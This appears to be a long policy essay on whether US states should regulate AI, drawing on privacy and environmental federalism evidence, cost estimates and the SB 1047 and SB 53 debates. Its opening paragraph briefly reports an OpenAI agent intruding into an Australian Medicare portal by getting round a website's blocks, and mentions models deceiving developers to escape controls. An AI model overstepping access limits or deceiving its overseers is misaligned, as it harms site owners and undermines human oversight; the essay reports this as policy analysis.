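Incident reports are harder to assess. Developers send them confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, which is due to publish anonymised summaries only from 2027. A low number of reports would be difficult to interpret, because most of the law's categories require death, injury or other actual harm. The OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal caused no known injury, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it in California. The law does cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, but an agent can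 get round a website's blocks without deceiving its developer. The June draft drops the requirement of actual harm, so it would cover more near misses.

### What a comparison of states can measure

Even decades of data might not show whether frontier laws prevent catastrophes. Suppose that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% without a law and 0.5% with it. The law would halve the yearly risk, but the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90% to about 95%. Near misses are more common, but a state that requires more reporting will record more of them, which could make its law look like a failure.

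The states also lack a comparison group. If SB 53 leads a developer to fix a dangerous fault, Texans get the safer model too. A researcher who compared the two states would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the law had done nothing. Texas also has less reason to pass its own law, since it already gets part of the benefit of California's. Brandeis's assurance that a state can experiment without risk to the rest of the country does not hold here either, because a badly designed California rule on training could delay or worsen a model for everyone, whereas Oklahoma's ice licences mainly affected Oklahomans.

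Rules on the use of AI are much easier to compare. If Ohio made employers check hiring software for bias and Indiana did not, researchers could measure how often employers in each state rejected applicants from different groups before and after the rule began. Economists regularly do this kind of work, and DellaVigna and Kim identified 170 working papers from 2012 to 2021 that used differences between states' policies.

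New South Wales's 2026 rule on software that allocates work is another good candidate, because workplace injuries are frequent and a researcher could compare warehouses there with similar ones in Queensland. The comparison would be less informative if a company with warehouses in both states changed its software everywhere. Colorado's original law would have suited such a study far better than the frontier laws do.

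Legislators can still learn about drafting, cost and administration from a trial of a frontier law without waiting for a catastrophe. The xAI framework has already exposed a drafting gap in SB 53. From 2028, Illinois will find out what an audit costs and whether enough qualified auditors exist. States could compare reporting deadlines sooner, because from January 2027 the same developer may have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If the two governments shared the reports, they could check what the earlier one missed and whether having it sooner let officials do anything useful.

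## What privacy law shows about spread, cost and uniformity

American states have regulated personal data for more than twenty years without a general federal privacy law. That is long enough to see how state rules for a digital industry spread and what they cost, and to estimate in one case whether they worked.

### Breach notification in fifty states

A 2002 California law, in force since July 2003, makes businesses tell Californians when an unauthorised person obtains certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name with a social security number. People who are notified can freeze their credit before a thief borrows in their name. Companies may also spend more on security to avoid having to send these notices.

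In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate customers. It first wrote to about 35,000 people in California, the only state that required it to. After officials elsewhere protested, it notified roughly 110,000 people in other states. Many legislatures soon passed breach laws of their own. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) counts 32 states with such laws in the first five years, 45 after ten and all fifty by 2018. Congress considered national versions but never passed one.

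Because states adopted breach disclosure laws at different times, researchers could estimate the laws' effect on identity theft. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used identity theft complaints that consumers filed with the FTC from 2002 to 2009. They compared the change in a state after it adopted a law with the change over the same period in states without one. This controls for lasting differences between states, such as a high fraud rate in one state, and for national trends, such as the growth of online shopping. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

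That number is not robust. The 2008 draft of the study found no statistically significant effect, and *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, reports an estimate of only 2% from data up to 2007. The laws may have taken time to work, or the effect may be too small to separate reliably from other changes in fraud.

The complaints are also an imperfect measure. Many victims never contact the FTC, and those who do often don't know how the thief got their details. A breach letter may prompt a complaint, which would make a law look less effective than it was. Spillovers would have the same effect, since a company that encrypts its database because of California's law protects Ohioans too. But the study could have overestimated the effect if states that adopted laws early were improving their policing of fraud at the same time.

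Individual laws' effects differed from the average. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari compared adopting states with weighted combinations of other states that had similar earlier trends. Basic duties to inform consumers had little effect, but requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced reported identity theft by about 10%. Laws that required notice even of low-risk breaches were associated with about 4% more reports of identity theft. The variation between states therefore produced useful evidence, though about two decades after California passed its law.

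### Comprehensive laws and the Virginia model

California also passed the first comprehensive state privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA). Campaigners had prepared a privacy measure for the November ballot, and the legislature offered to pass a statute if they withdrew it. Since 2020, Californians have been able to find out what information a business has about them, have it deleted and stop its sale.

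Virginia passed a different law in 2021, and most states that legislated later have used it as their model. The table compares Virginia's law with California's, including California's later amendments and regulations.

| | California | Virginia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as selling data | An exchange for money or anything else of value | An exchange for money |
| Opting out through a browser signal | Businesses must honour it | No such duty |
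| Sensitive data, such as health or precise location | Consumers can limit its use | Businesses need consent first |
| Lawsuits by individuals | After some data breaches | None |
| Enforcement | A privacy agency and the attorney general | The attorney general |
| Time to correct a violation before a penalty | At the state's discretion | 30 days |

Virginia's law is weaker on most of these points, though it is stricter on consent for sensitive data. The number of states with comprehensive laws rose from 20 to 24 in the six months to June 2026, according to Byte Back (2026), a blog on data law. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) finds that the new laws, in Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont, largely follow the familiar framework. Massachusetts may depart from that framework. WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026) reports that the state's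 House voted 146 to 0 in June for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data and let individuals sue in some cases.

The direct evidence points to lobbying as the main reason for the similarity. Reuters reported in 2021 that an Amazon lobbyist had given Senator David Marsden, who sponsored Virginia's bill, the draft it was based on. Jordan Crenshaw (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, calls Virginia's model the "Consensus Privacy Approach" and describes California and Maryland as outliers. The states that adopted the model include Republican Texas and Democratic New Jersey, so its spread doesn't fit the partisan pattern that DellaVigna and Kim found for many recent laws and is better explained by national companies promoting a template.

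The states also show some sign of learning. Colorado and Connecticut took Virginia's structure but made businesses honour browser signals, and Connecticut has since amended its law again. Eight state regulators formed a group to coordinate enforcement in April 2025, according to Quarles' *State Privacy Enforcement Heats Up* (2025). But this learning is about drafting and enforcement, and gives little evidence of whether the laws protect anyone.

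Utah and Iowa instead passed narrower versions. They probably weren't competing for business, because these laws protect a state's residents wherever the company is based. A retailer can't escape Virginia's law by moving its headquarters to Utah, so Utah gains few jobs by being lenient. Its legislators more likely wanted a lenient law, or heard mainly from companies that did.

Even a strict law may achieve little. California requires data brokers, companies that trade in information about people they have no dealings with, to register and publish how they handle consumers' requests. Ho (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, found that only 9% of 522 registered brokers complied fully with the transparency rules. In a sample of 250, 43% made it impossible for consumers to exercise all of their rights. A legislature that copied California's statute without funding enforcement would probably get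 a similar result.

### The $55 billion estimate

People who want a single national law often cite two estimates of what state privacy laws cost. The first comes from *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues, 2019), prepared for California's attorney general. It estimated that regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act would cost between $467 million and $16.5 billion over a decade, and gave a "back of the envelope" figure of $55 billion for initial compliance with the whole act.

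The costs came from a survey of firms with more than 500 employees. The assumed cost was $2 million for each firm of that size, $450,000 for firms with 100 to 500 employees, $100,000 for those with 20 to 100 and $50,000 for anything smaller. The estimate also assumed that the act would cover 75% of California's businesses, or about 570,000 firms.

The large firms account for at most $20 billion of the total, since there are only 9,858 of them. The rest depends on guesses about businesses the survey didn't cover, so the assessment describes its figure as an upper bound. It could identify only 15,643 firms likely to exceed the act's revenue threshold of $25 million, and at the same cost per firm these would pay about $22 billion. That figure understates the total, because the act also covers firms below the revenue threshold if they handle enough data. A website with 137 Californian visitors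 a day could have crossed the original data threshold of 50,000 people a year.

The $55 billion is also a one-time cost. The California Department of Finance (2019) accepted the method but wrote that the initial cost "may be up to" that amount, and that the change might be smaller for companies that already followed European rules. The estimate omits businesses outside California and the cost of differences between states.

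### The $1 trillion estimate

The second figure comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants a federal law to override state laws. Castro and colleagues estimated for ITIF that fifty state laws would cost businesses outside the state that passed each law between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over a decade.

They listed 15 kinds of privacy restriction that states passed between 2003 and 2021. Each state's score was the number it had adopted, plus the number each other state had adopted multiplied by that other state's share of national retail, finance and advertising. They then multiplied the score by a measure of how heavily each industry relies on software, and tested whether industries with higher scores earned less, after allowing for the size of the state's economy, the year and the industry.

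Each extra point on the combined index was associated with a 0.39% fall in earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Castro and colleagues counted the CCPA as ten restrictions, so they attributed a 3.9% fall to it, or $46 billion a year in California. For the projection, they assumed that every state would pass a law counted as ten, four or two restrictions, and that these laws would spread about as fast as breach laws had.

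The result holds only if this association is causal. The regression does not include a separate baseline for each state, so lasting differences between, for example, California's banks and Virginia's could look like an effect of privacy law. Romanosky and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring changes within states.

A more basic problem is that the index counts restrictions without measuring how they differ. If Ohio copied Virginia's law word for word, Ohio's law would add as much to the estimate as an equally long law that contradicted Virginia's, even though a company could reuse most of its software and legal work to comply with the copy. The estimate therefore can't separate the cost of differences between state laws from the cost of regulating privacy in many states, and most state laws have turned out to be similar.

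Castro and colleagues cite the closeness of their $46 billion estimate to the earlier $55 billion estimate as proof of accuracy, but theirs is a one-time cost and they describe the earlier one as annual. Another ITIF (2022) report estimates that a strict federal law modelled on Europe's would cost $122 billion a year and a narrower one $6 billion. By ITIF's estimates, a privacy law's requirements can affect its cost more than the number of governments legislating.

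### What companies have actually paid

Later studies use real accounts and prices, but they measure the effect of California's law alone. *The cost of privacy* (Gupta, McGowan and Ongena, 2023) compared banks based in California with banks elsewhere. After the state passed the CCPA, Californian banks' spending on legal work, data processing and telecommunications rose by $471 per million dollars of assets relative to the others. For the average bank this was $880,000 a quarter, or about $3.5 million a year. Spending rose while banks were preparing for the law and stayed higher afterwards. The 2019 assessment had assumed that large firms would pay $2 million once, so it may have underestimated the cost for banks even if it overestimated the cost for corner shops.

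The same study found that mortgage rates rose by just under 0.05 percentage points compared with neighbouring states, adding $4,350 to the lifetime cost of an average loan. These effects are surprisingly large, because the CCPA exempts data already covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what a borrower tells a bank. Because only California passed the law, the estimates could also include the effects of anything else that affected Californian banks after 2018.

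Other evidence is more favourable to the act. *Privacy regulation and fintech lending*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, found that online lenders could offer significantly lower rates than banks after the law took effect, because they had better access to applicants' data. This finding compares online lenders with banks, so it does not show that borrowers as a whole paid less. In *Does consumer privacy act influence firm performance in the retail industry?*, Patel, Oghazi and Arunachalam found no meaningful reaction in retailers' share prices when California passed the law, but investors may have been relieved that it replaced the ballot measure.

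None of these studies measures how much a second state's different law adds to the cost of complying with the first, which Congress would need to know to judge the case for uniformity. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *The Compliance Tightrope* (2026) describes two ways for companies to comply, by using uniform rules or by following each state's exact requirements. Uniform rules avoid the need to build many versions of a product but can rule out uses of data that most states allow, so the added cost varies with the business.

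### Why Congress has not passed a privacy law

Members of both parties have supported a national privacy law for years, but they disagree about preemption and about whether individuals should be able to sue. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have displaced much of California's law, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, did not bring it to a floor vote. Business groups objected that it displaced too little state law. The Chamber's Crenshaw argued that it would create a new patchwork because it overrode state laws only on matters it covered, and he cited the $1 trillion estimate. A second bipartisan attempt failed in 2024, again with preemption in dispute, according to IAPP's *US state privacy laws overview* (2025).

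The latest major proposal is the SECURE Data Act, a House Republican bill that would set a national ceiling. At a hearing on 3 June 2026, supporters described it as a commonsense extension of the state laws, while opponents called it a weak framework that favoured companies, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. The head of Kentucky's chamber of commerce said small businesses were struggling with rules that differ between states, and the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said the country was "competing with China to innovate" (IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026)). Hawaii's consumer protection office objected that a ceiling would stop the state legislature from responding to new technologies (Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026)). Congress has not passed the bill.

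The backers' argument is awkward because, if the state laws are similar enough for Congress to extend, the differences between them probably don't cost very much. Where the differences are large, as with California and Maryland, a federal ceiling would take away rights people already have. Backers can fairly answer that businesses also want protection from future changes, but Hawaii's office objects to such protection. Delay has made preemption harder because each new state law gives more members of Congress something to defend at home.

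### Canada and Germany

Canada's federal privacy act covers private businesses across the country, but the federal cabinet can exempt activities within a province whose own law is "substantially similar". Congress has not tried this compromise. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have general privacy laws with this status, and some other provinces have it for their health information laws. The provincial law must offer equivalent protection, independent oversight and a means of redress, but it doesn't have to use the same words, so Quebec was able to add its rules on automated decisions without losing the exemption.

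A clothing shop in Vancouver follows British Columbia's privacy law for its local customers. A bank in the same city follows the federal act because banking is a federal industry. The federal act also covers personal data that crosses provincial borders in the course of business. The boundary between the two laws can be confusing, so federal and provincial commissioners often investigate together, as they did with OpenAI. The arrangement spares most local firms from following two sets of rules and gives provinces a minimum standard to meet. Its weakness is that the federal cabinet decides which provincial laws are similar enough to the federal act.

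Germany's main privacy law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, applies nationwide, but 18 authorities enforce it, not counting special ones for churches and broadcasters. Each Land has one, except Bavaria, which has two, and a federal commissioner supervises federal bodies and a few industries. The 18 authorities meet in the Datenschutzkonferenz, a conference whose decisions do not legally bind them.

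Authorities have sometimes interpreted the same law differently. In 2020 the conference voted only nine to eight to endorse an assessment that public bodies could not lawfully use Microsoft's office software under its contract terms at the time. Several authorities in the minority publicly called the assessment too sweeping. A company with offices in two Länder could face such disagreement even if both had identical laws.

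A 2024 federal bill would have given the conference of German data protection authorities a legal basis, but not the power to bind its members, partly because the constitution limits joint administration by federal and state authorities. The bill lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed. The next coalition agreed in 2025 to try to concentrate supervision of businesses in the federal data protection commissioner's office. Businesses would gain a single interpretation of the law, but smaller firms might lose a nearby authority that knows them.

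### Lessons for AI

Most of this experience is relevant to the deployment of AI. A state that requires chatbots to identify themselves, or employers to explain automated rejections, protects its own residents much as a privacy law does. Companies can often follow such a rule only where it applies. Frankenreiter found that many American online services gave European users privacy terms that they did not give Americans. In *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, Feamster, Frankenreiter and Strahilevitz found that some websites showed California's opt-out link in every state studied. They also found that many websites subject to the act offered no way to opt out.

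States should therefore expect companies to promote a common template for AI products, and should judge it by its content as well as its convenience. Kesari's results also support reporting AI incidents to a regulator as well as to the people affected. If Congress legislated on deployment, it could use Canada's test to exempt states with equivalent rules. It would also need a way to settle disagreements between enforcers.

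Privacy law is a much weaker comparison for model development. Hiding an opt-out link from visitors in Ohio costs a company much less than training a separate frontier model for them, so complying with conflicting state rules on training could cost far more than adding another privacy notice. The small-business costs that dominate the $55 billion estimate matter less here, because the state frontier laws mainly apply to very large companies.

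AI safety also has no equivalent of the complaints the FTC collects, which gave researchers enough cases to detect a change of a few percent, and waiting fifteen years for a safety rule to reach every state would be irresponsible. Even privacy law is harder to divide by state when it applies to training AI models. A business can delete a Californian's row from a customer database and keep everyone else's, but removing what a model has learned from that row may require retraining the model, which people in all fifty states use.

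## Whether competing states lower their standards

A retailer that sells to Virginians cannot escape Virginia's privacy law by moving to Utah. But an AI company might escape a state's rule on training by training its models elsewhere, and the state might weaken the rule to keep the company's jobs and taxes. Even if no company can leave, a state may reject a worthwhile rule because most of the people it would protect live in other states. Economists have studied both problems for decades, mainly with evidence on pollution.

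### The decentralisation theorem

The economist Wallace Oates's decentralisation theorem of 1972 gives two main conditions under which states should decide for themselves. The national government must have no cost advantage, and one state's choice must not affect people in another. If each state then chooses the level of protection that suits it best, the country is at least as well off as under any single national level (quoted in Millimet's 2013 survey of the evidence, *Environmental Federalism*).

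Let Wᵢ(q) be the net benefit to state i of protection level q, and let bᵢ be the level that benefits state i most. For every uniform level q:

W₁(b₁) + W₂(b₂) + … + Wₙ(bₙ) ≥ W₁(q) + W₂(q) + … + Wₙ(q)

Each term on the left is at least as large as the matching term on the right, because bᵢ is state i's best level. Spillovers can make the inequality fail. If a weak rule in Texas harms people in Ohio, Ohio's net benefit depends on both states' choices, and Texas has little reason to count that harm.

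Drinking water comes close to meeting the condition, since the people who drink it also pay to treat it. In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) reports an estimate that a uniform American standard for one group of contaminants cost households on the smallest water systems at least $650 a year more than it was worth to them, and that only customers of the largest systems gained.

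Air pollution clearly violates the condition. According to *Downwind and Out*, 50% to 75% of power plant emissions leave the state within 12 hours. Millimet describes a simulation of the American electricity industry in which a uniform national policy came within 0.2% of the best possible result, while letting each state pursue its own interest reduced welfare by 31.5%.

However, larger spillovers can sometimes strengthen the case for state control. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that this can happen when states would spend more on a public service than the national government would, because people also benefit from what other states provide. This may apply to American AI policy in 2026, since three states have frontier safety laws and Congress has passed none.

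### An invented example

Suppose a rule on training frontier models would save the country $1 billion in expected harm and cost developers $300 million. The harm would be spread evenly across the population, but the cost would fall on the states where developers have their staff and owners. State A has 12% of the population and bears 80% of the cost, while State B has 4% and bears 1%.

Now suppose a second rule, on hiring software, would save and cost the same amounts if every state adopted it. Each state regulates its own employers. The rule's cost to them is proportional to the state's population, and 90% of the harm they cause falls on the state's residents. The table shows what each state would gain and lose by adopting either rule.

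| Rule | State | Gain to residents | Cost to the state | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | A | $120 million | $240 million | Refuses |
| Training | B | $40 million | $3 million | Accepts |
| Use | A | $108 million | $36 million | Accepts |
| Use | B | $36 million | $12 million | Accepts |

State A refuses a training rule that would leave the country $700 million better off. It accepts such a rule only if the national benefit is more than about 6.7 times the cost. That ratio is State A's share of the cost divided by its share of the population.

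State B makes the opposite mistake by accepting any training rule whose national benefit is more than a quarter of its cost. If the rule cost developers $3,000 million, the country would lose a net $2,000 million, but State B would still accept it because the state would gain $40 million and lose $30 million.

For the rule on use, the states' interests nearly match the country's. Adopting the rule in State B would prevent $40 million of harm in total, so the state would wrongly refuse to adopt it only if it cost the state's employers between $36 million and $40 million.

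Whether State A accepts the rule depends on who ultimately pays for it. If developers passed two-thirds of the $300 million on to customers across the country, State A would bear $80 million of the remaining $100 million and $24 million of the $200 million in higher prices. Its total loss of $104 million would be less than its gain, so it would accept the rule.

State B resembles the American states that made few cars in the early 1960s. Several were adopting strict exhaust rules, knowing that people elsewhere would bear much of the cost. The car industry therefore supported the first national statute on vehicle pollution in 1965, according to Millimet. AI companies that ask Congress to preempt state laws may have a similar motive.

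### The race to the bottom

State A refuses the training rule even if no developer can move. A race to the bottom is a separate problem that can occur without spillovers, but only if companies can move. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997) compares it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two states each have an AI laboratory that brings them $30 million a year in wages and taxes, and a safety rule worth $20 million a year after costs. If only one state drops its rule, the other state's laboratory will move there. The state that dropped its rule gains $10 million a year overall, and the other loses $30 million. If both drop their rules, the laboratories stay where they are and each state loses $20 million. Each state does better by dropping its rule whatever the other does, so both will drop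 their rules unless a national minimum prevents it.

Revesz, an American legal scholar, has attacked the theory since 1992. Revesz (1997) restates the argument in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, starting by comparing states to sellers in an ordinary market. A state sells companies the right to locate there, at a price that includes taxes and the cost of obeying its rules. Competition between sellers is usually good for society, so Revesz argues that people who think competition between states is harmful should explain why.

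The second step relies on a model that Oates and Robert Schwab published in 1988. In the model, many small states compete for capital, which can move freely, while workers stay where they are. More capital raises wages. Each state chooses a tax on capital and a limit on pollution, and no pollution crosses borders.

In this model, a state taxes companies just enough to pay for the services they use, such as fire protection, because a higher tax would drive away capital and cost workers more in wages than it raised. The state loosens its pollution limit only until the extra wages equal what residents would pay to avoid the extra pollution. That limit is also the best one for the country, so competition between states does no damage.

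The third step in the argument is that when the model's assumptions fail, competition can produce standards that are too strict as well as ones that are too weak. If a state taxes companies more than the services it provides them cost, each new company brings extra revenue, so the state loosens its rules too much in order to attract more. If it subsidises companies, it has a reason to be too strict. A company with market power may win a weak standard, and a state with market power may impose one that is too strict.

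Finally, even if states do compete by lowering their standards, a national environmental rule may only shift that competition to other policies. States that cannot compete by allowing pollution could weaken their worker safety rules or cut taxes until public services suffered. Ending this competition would therefore require national control of almost everything states do.

The argument shows that states won't inevitably race to lower their standards, but it is weaker for frontier AI than for ordinary factories. Only a few companies train frontier models, so each may be able to bargain with a governor. California also taxes their employees' large incomes and share gains, so it would lose more if a company left than the argument assumes.

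The fourth step is also weaker when the stakes differ. If a national safety rule made states compete through tax breaks instead, residents might get worse roads, but the country would be better protected against a catastrophe. Revesz accepts that a national rule is worthwhile if its benefits exceed the damage it shifts to other programmes.

Another critic, the legal scholar Swire, notes that national politics may protect the environment better than state politics. This argument was especially persuasive around 1970, when many people thought the states had failed. Revesz doubts it, because industry can also outspend scattered citizens in the national capital.

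Oates considers the theory inconclusive and thinks what matters is the size of any distortion. The nearest estimate concerns taxes. In one model of states competing for capital, the loss was typically less than 3% of tax revenue. That figure does not apply directly to safety rules, where a single mistake could do far more damage.

### The California effect

A strict standard in one state can also lead other governments to raise theirs, which the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California had set stricter vehicle emission standards than the rest of the United States, under an exception in federal law, and other governments later raised theirs. Companies that must meet a strict standard in a large market may decide to meet it everywhere, which gives them a reason to want their competitors held to it too.

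The effect occurs only if the market is too valuable to abandon and the rule applies to anything sold there, wherever the company makes it. Making one version of the product must also be cheaper than making two. Regulators need enough expertise to detect violations, or companies could claim to comply and change nothing.

The California effect should be strongest for rules on training, because a separate frontier model for one state would cost far more than a separate privacy notice. Spillovers are also largest for training. The effect would not apply to a model that a company uses only internally and outside the state.

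In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) tested whether other states followed California's overall spending on pollution control between 1977 and 1994. They found that California had at best a minor influence, even on its immediate neighbours. This is a reason not to assume that California always leads, but the study measured the cost of pollution control within each state. A rule on how a Californian factory operates does not affect a factory in Nevada, so the result is weak evidence about rules on products sold in California.

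### Whether stricter rules drive companies away

Early studies found that environmental rules had little effect on where companies built factories. Later ones, with better data, found a clear effect on heavily polluting industries. American counties that fail national air quality standards must regulate polluters more strictly, so researchers can compare them with counties that pass.

Two of the studies that Millimet surveys estimated the size of the effect. Becker and Henderson (2000) used plant records from 1963 to 1992 in four industries, including organic chemicals, and estimated that failing the standards reduced the number of new plants in a county by 26% to 45%. Greenstone (2002) estimated that failing counties lost about 600,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987 relative to counties that passed. Some of those jobs may have moved to counties that passed, so the estimate doesn't measure national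 losses.

In most industries, pollution control is a small part of total costs and has little influence on where firms locate. Complying with the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois also costs little compared with training a frontier model, since the laws mostly require documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits. The pollution studies therefore give little reason to expect these laws to make developers move. A law that delayed every release by six months could have a larger effect.

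Officials may respond to the threat of companies moving even if few would move. In one survey of state environmental agencies that Oates cites, 88% of officials said that concern about industry moving affected decisions in their state. In a 2005 survey described by Millimet, over 70% thought environmental rules were important to companies' choice of location, but they ranked taxes, transport and labour higher. Almost 60% said that worries about industry were important in discouraging stricter standards. Only about a third of the officials surveyed in 2005 responded, so that survey's results may not represent all agencies.

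### What states did with more freedom

In the 1980s the Reagan administration gave the states more responsibility for environmental programmes and cut federal funding. If national control had been preventing a race to the bottom, pollution should then have worsened.

List and Gerking (2000), in *Regulatory Federalism and Environmental Protection in the United States*, looked for such a change in data on manufacturers' spending on pollution control from 1973 to 1990 and on emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from 1929 to 1994. They separated lasting differences between states from changes over time and allowed for other influences such as income. They found no evidence that emissions rose in the 1980s and some evidence that sulphur dioxide emissions fell. Spending rose in some industries and fell in others.

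Millimet's own 2003 study used the same data but let the importance of the other influences change over time. According to the 2013 survey, the study found that the handover had little connection to emissions and that spending on pollution control was higher than expected.

Neither study shows what states would do without national rules, because national air standards stayed in force and limited how far states could lower their own. A fall in emissions also does not show that competition did no harm, since a state can reduce pollution by less than its residents want.

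The years before the Clean Air Act of 1970 are better evidence of how states act without a strong national minimum. Oates notes that 82 local air pollution programmes existed by 1956, and that national emissions of soot and other particles fell from the late 1940s. But emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide kept growing until about 1970. The difference may be partly because residents could see smoke and complain about it. Voters may likewise notice a faulty chatbot sooner than a dangerous ability in an unreleased model.

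Potoski (2001) asked whether US states adopted stricter standards than the national ones. Of the 38 states that answered a 1998 survey, eleven had set a stricter air quality standard for at least one of six major pollutants, and eight had stricter rules for new sources of pollution. According to Millimet, Potoski concluded that there was no evidence of a race to the bottom.

That conclusion is too strong, because 27 of the states that answered had not exceeded any of the six air quality standards. Oates plays down the states that had, and argues that national standards were already so strict that states had little reason to go further. The 27 states may have held back for that reason or because they feared losing industry, and the survey cannot show which. It does show that competition did not force every state down to the national minimum.

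Some US states have "no more stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, compared when states adopted these laws and how broad they were, and found that economic competition between states helped the laws spread. If state legislatures adopted similar laws for AI safety, few states might exceed a national minimum, even if national law left them free to do so.

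### Whether states follow each other up or down

If states are racing to the bottom, a state should weaken its rules when a competitor becomes more lenient, but face less pressure to respond when a competitor becomes stricter.

In another 2002 paper, Fredriksson and Millimet found the opposite. Using data from 1977 to 1994, they compared what factories in each of 48 states spent on pollution control with the spending expected from the state's mix of industries. According to Millimet, a state responded to changes in neighbouring states only if they were stricter than it was. States appeared to become stricter in response to strict neighbours, but not more lenient in response to lenient ones.

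Enforcement data are less reassuring. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) examined US states' inspections and penalties under national air, water and waste laws from 1985 to 2000. When neighbouring states increased enforcement by 10%, a state increased its own by 5% to 15%. States were therefore reacting to each other, but this average does not show whether they followed their neighbours' cuts in enforcement more closely than their increases.

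Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, did find competing states lowering their standards. The 23 states studied, which enforced rules on surface mines between 1987 and 1999, responded to their neighbours only when the neighbours were more lenient.

In a newer study, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of enforcement against surface mines and air polluters. They found the pattern that the theory predicts, and for mining it was stronger under Republican presidents. This is better evidence of a race than the 2006 mining study because it covers a longer period and a second kind of regulation.

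The conflict with the spending data may partly reflect what researchers measured. Companies may keep running equipment they have already bought, whereas officials can cancel an inspection without changing any law. Competition could therefore weaken enforcement while the statutes stay the same. In Germany, the Länder cannot weaken the EU's AI Act, but they could inspect less often. Studies of whether states compete by lowering AI standards should therefore count investigations and penalties as well as new laws.

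These studies also cannot prove why states copy each other. The states may be competing for companies, responding to the same pollution, or trying to satisfy voters who compare them with their neighbours. The studies do not establish the right level of protection either, so even if standards clearly rise, they could still be too weak or become too strict.

### Pollution that crosses state lines

The evidence on spillovers is more consistent. *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* (Sigman 2005) uses data from 501 river monitoring stations from 1973 to 1995. The Clean Water Act let states take over permits and enforcement from the federal environmental agency, and they did so at different times. This allowed Sigman to compare water quality at the same station before and after the state upstream took control.

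Water quality was 4% lower downstream of states that had taken control. The estimated cost to people downstream was $17 million in 1983. State control did not noticeably worsen a state's water overall, which suggests that officials were neglecting pollution that flowed to their neighbours rather than pollution in general.

When Sigman used yearly averages instead of summer readings, the downstream effect fell to 2% and was no longer statistically significant. A 6% reduction on rivers that form state borders also shrank and lost significance in one version of the analysis. The $17 million estimate excludes the cost of extra cleaning downstream and the money upstream states saved, so it does not measure the full loss to the country.

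Studies using other methods have produced similar findings. According to Millimet, Gray and Shadbegian (2004) studied 409 pulp and paper mills and found that benefits to people in other states influenced sulphur dioxide emissions only a third as much as benefits inside the state.

A national law can also make spillovers worse if it measures the wrong thing. Compliance with the Clean Air Act depended partly on the air within a state's own borders, so states had a reason to let factories build tall chimneys that sent the pollution elsewhere. Revesz reports that the United States had two chimneys more than 500 feet high in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. An AI law that required testing only for released models could similarly encourage developers to keep their riskiest work internal.

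In theory, international trade can make regulation stricter. A province that exports most of its paper can require cleaner mills and let foreign customers pay part of the cost through higher prices. McAusland and Millimet (2013) studied trade among American states, among Canadian provinces and between the two countries, using data from 1997 and 2002. They found that international trade reduced reported emissions more than domestic trade did, as the theory predicts. But Millimet calls the evidence indirect, because the study measured emissions and did not observe how governments chose their rules.

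### SB 1047 and threats to leave California

California's SB 1047 led to the best-known relocation threat over AI safety. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Before training, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have required yearly audits by outside auditors and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

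California's legislature passed the bill in August 2024. OpenAI's Jason Kwon had warned its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, because it applied to developers that did business in California wherever they were based.

Wiener was right that SB 1047 gave developers little legal incentive to leave California. A developer could escape the bill only by giving up its Californian customers as well as its offices, which would cost far more than an audit. But founders also choose locations for political or personal reasons. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that X and SpaceX would move their headquarters to Texas, citing a Californian law on pupils' gender identity. He supported SB 1047 the next month.

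Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The threats may have influenced his decision, although the message does not prove it.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The law relies on disclosure and incident reports and does not let the state block a release. No frontier developer has clearly left California because of the law, though it has been in force for less than a year. xAI published the safety framework that SB 53 requires, though a thin one, and challenged the state's separate law on training data in court.

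Other opponents of state regulation have turned to national politics. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Moving does not free a company from a law that applies wherever the company is based, so trying to change the law makes more sense.

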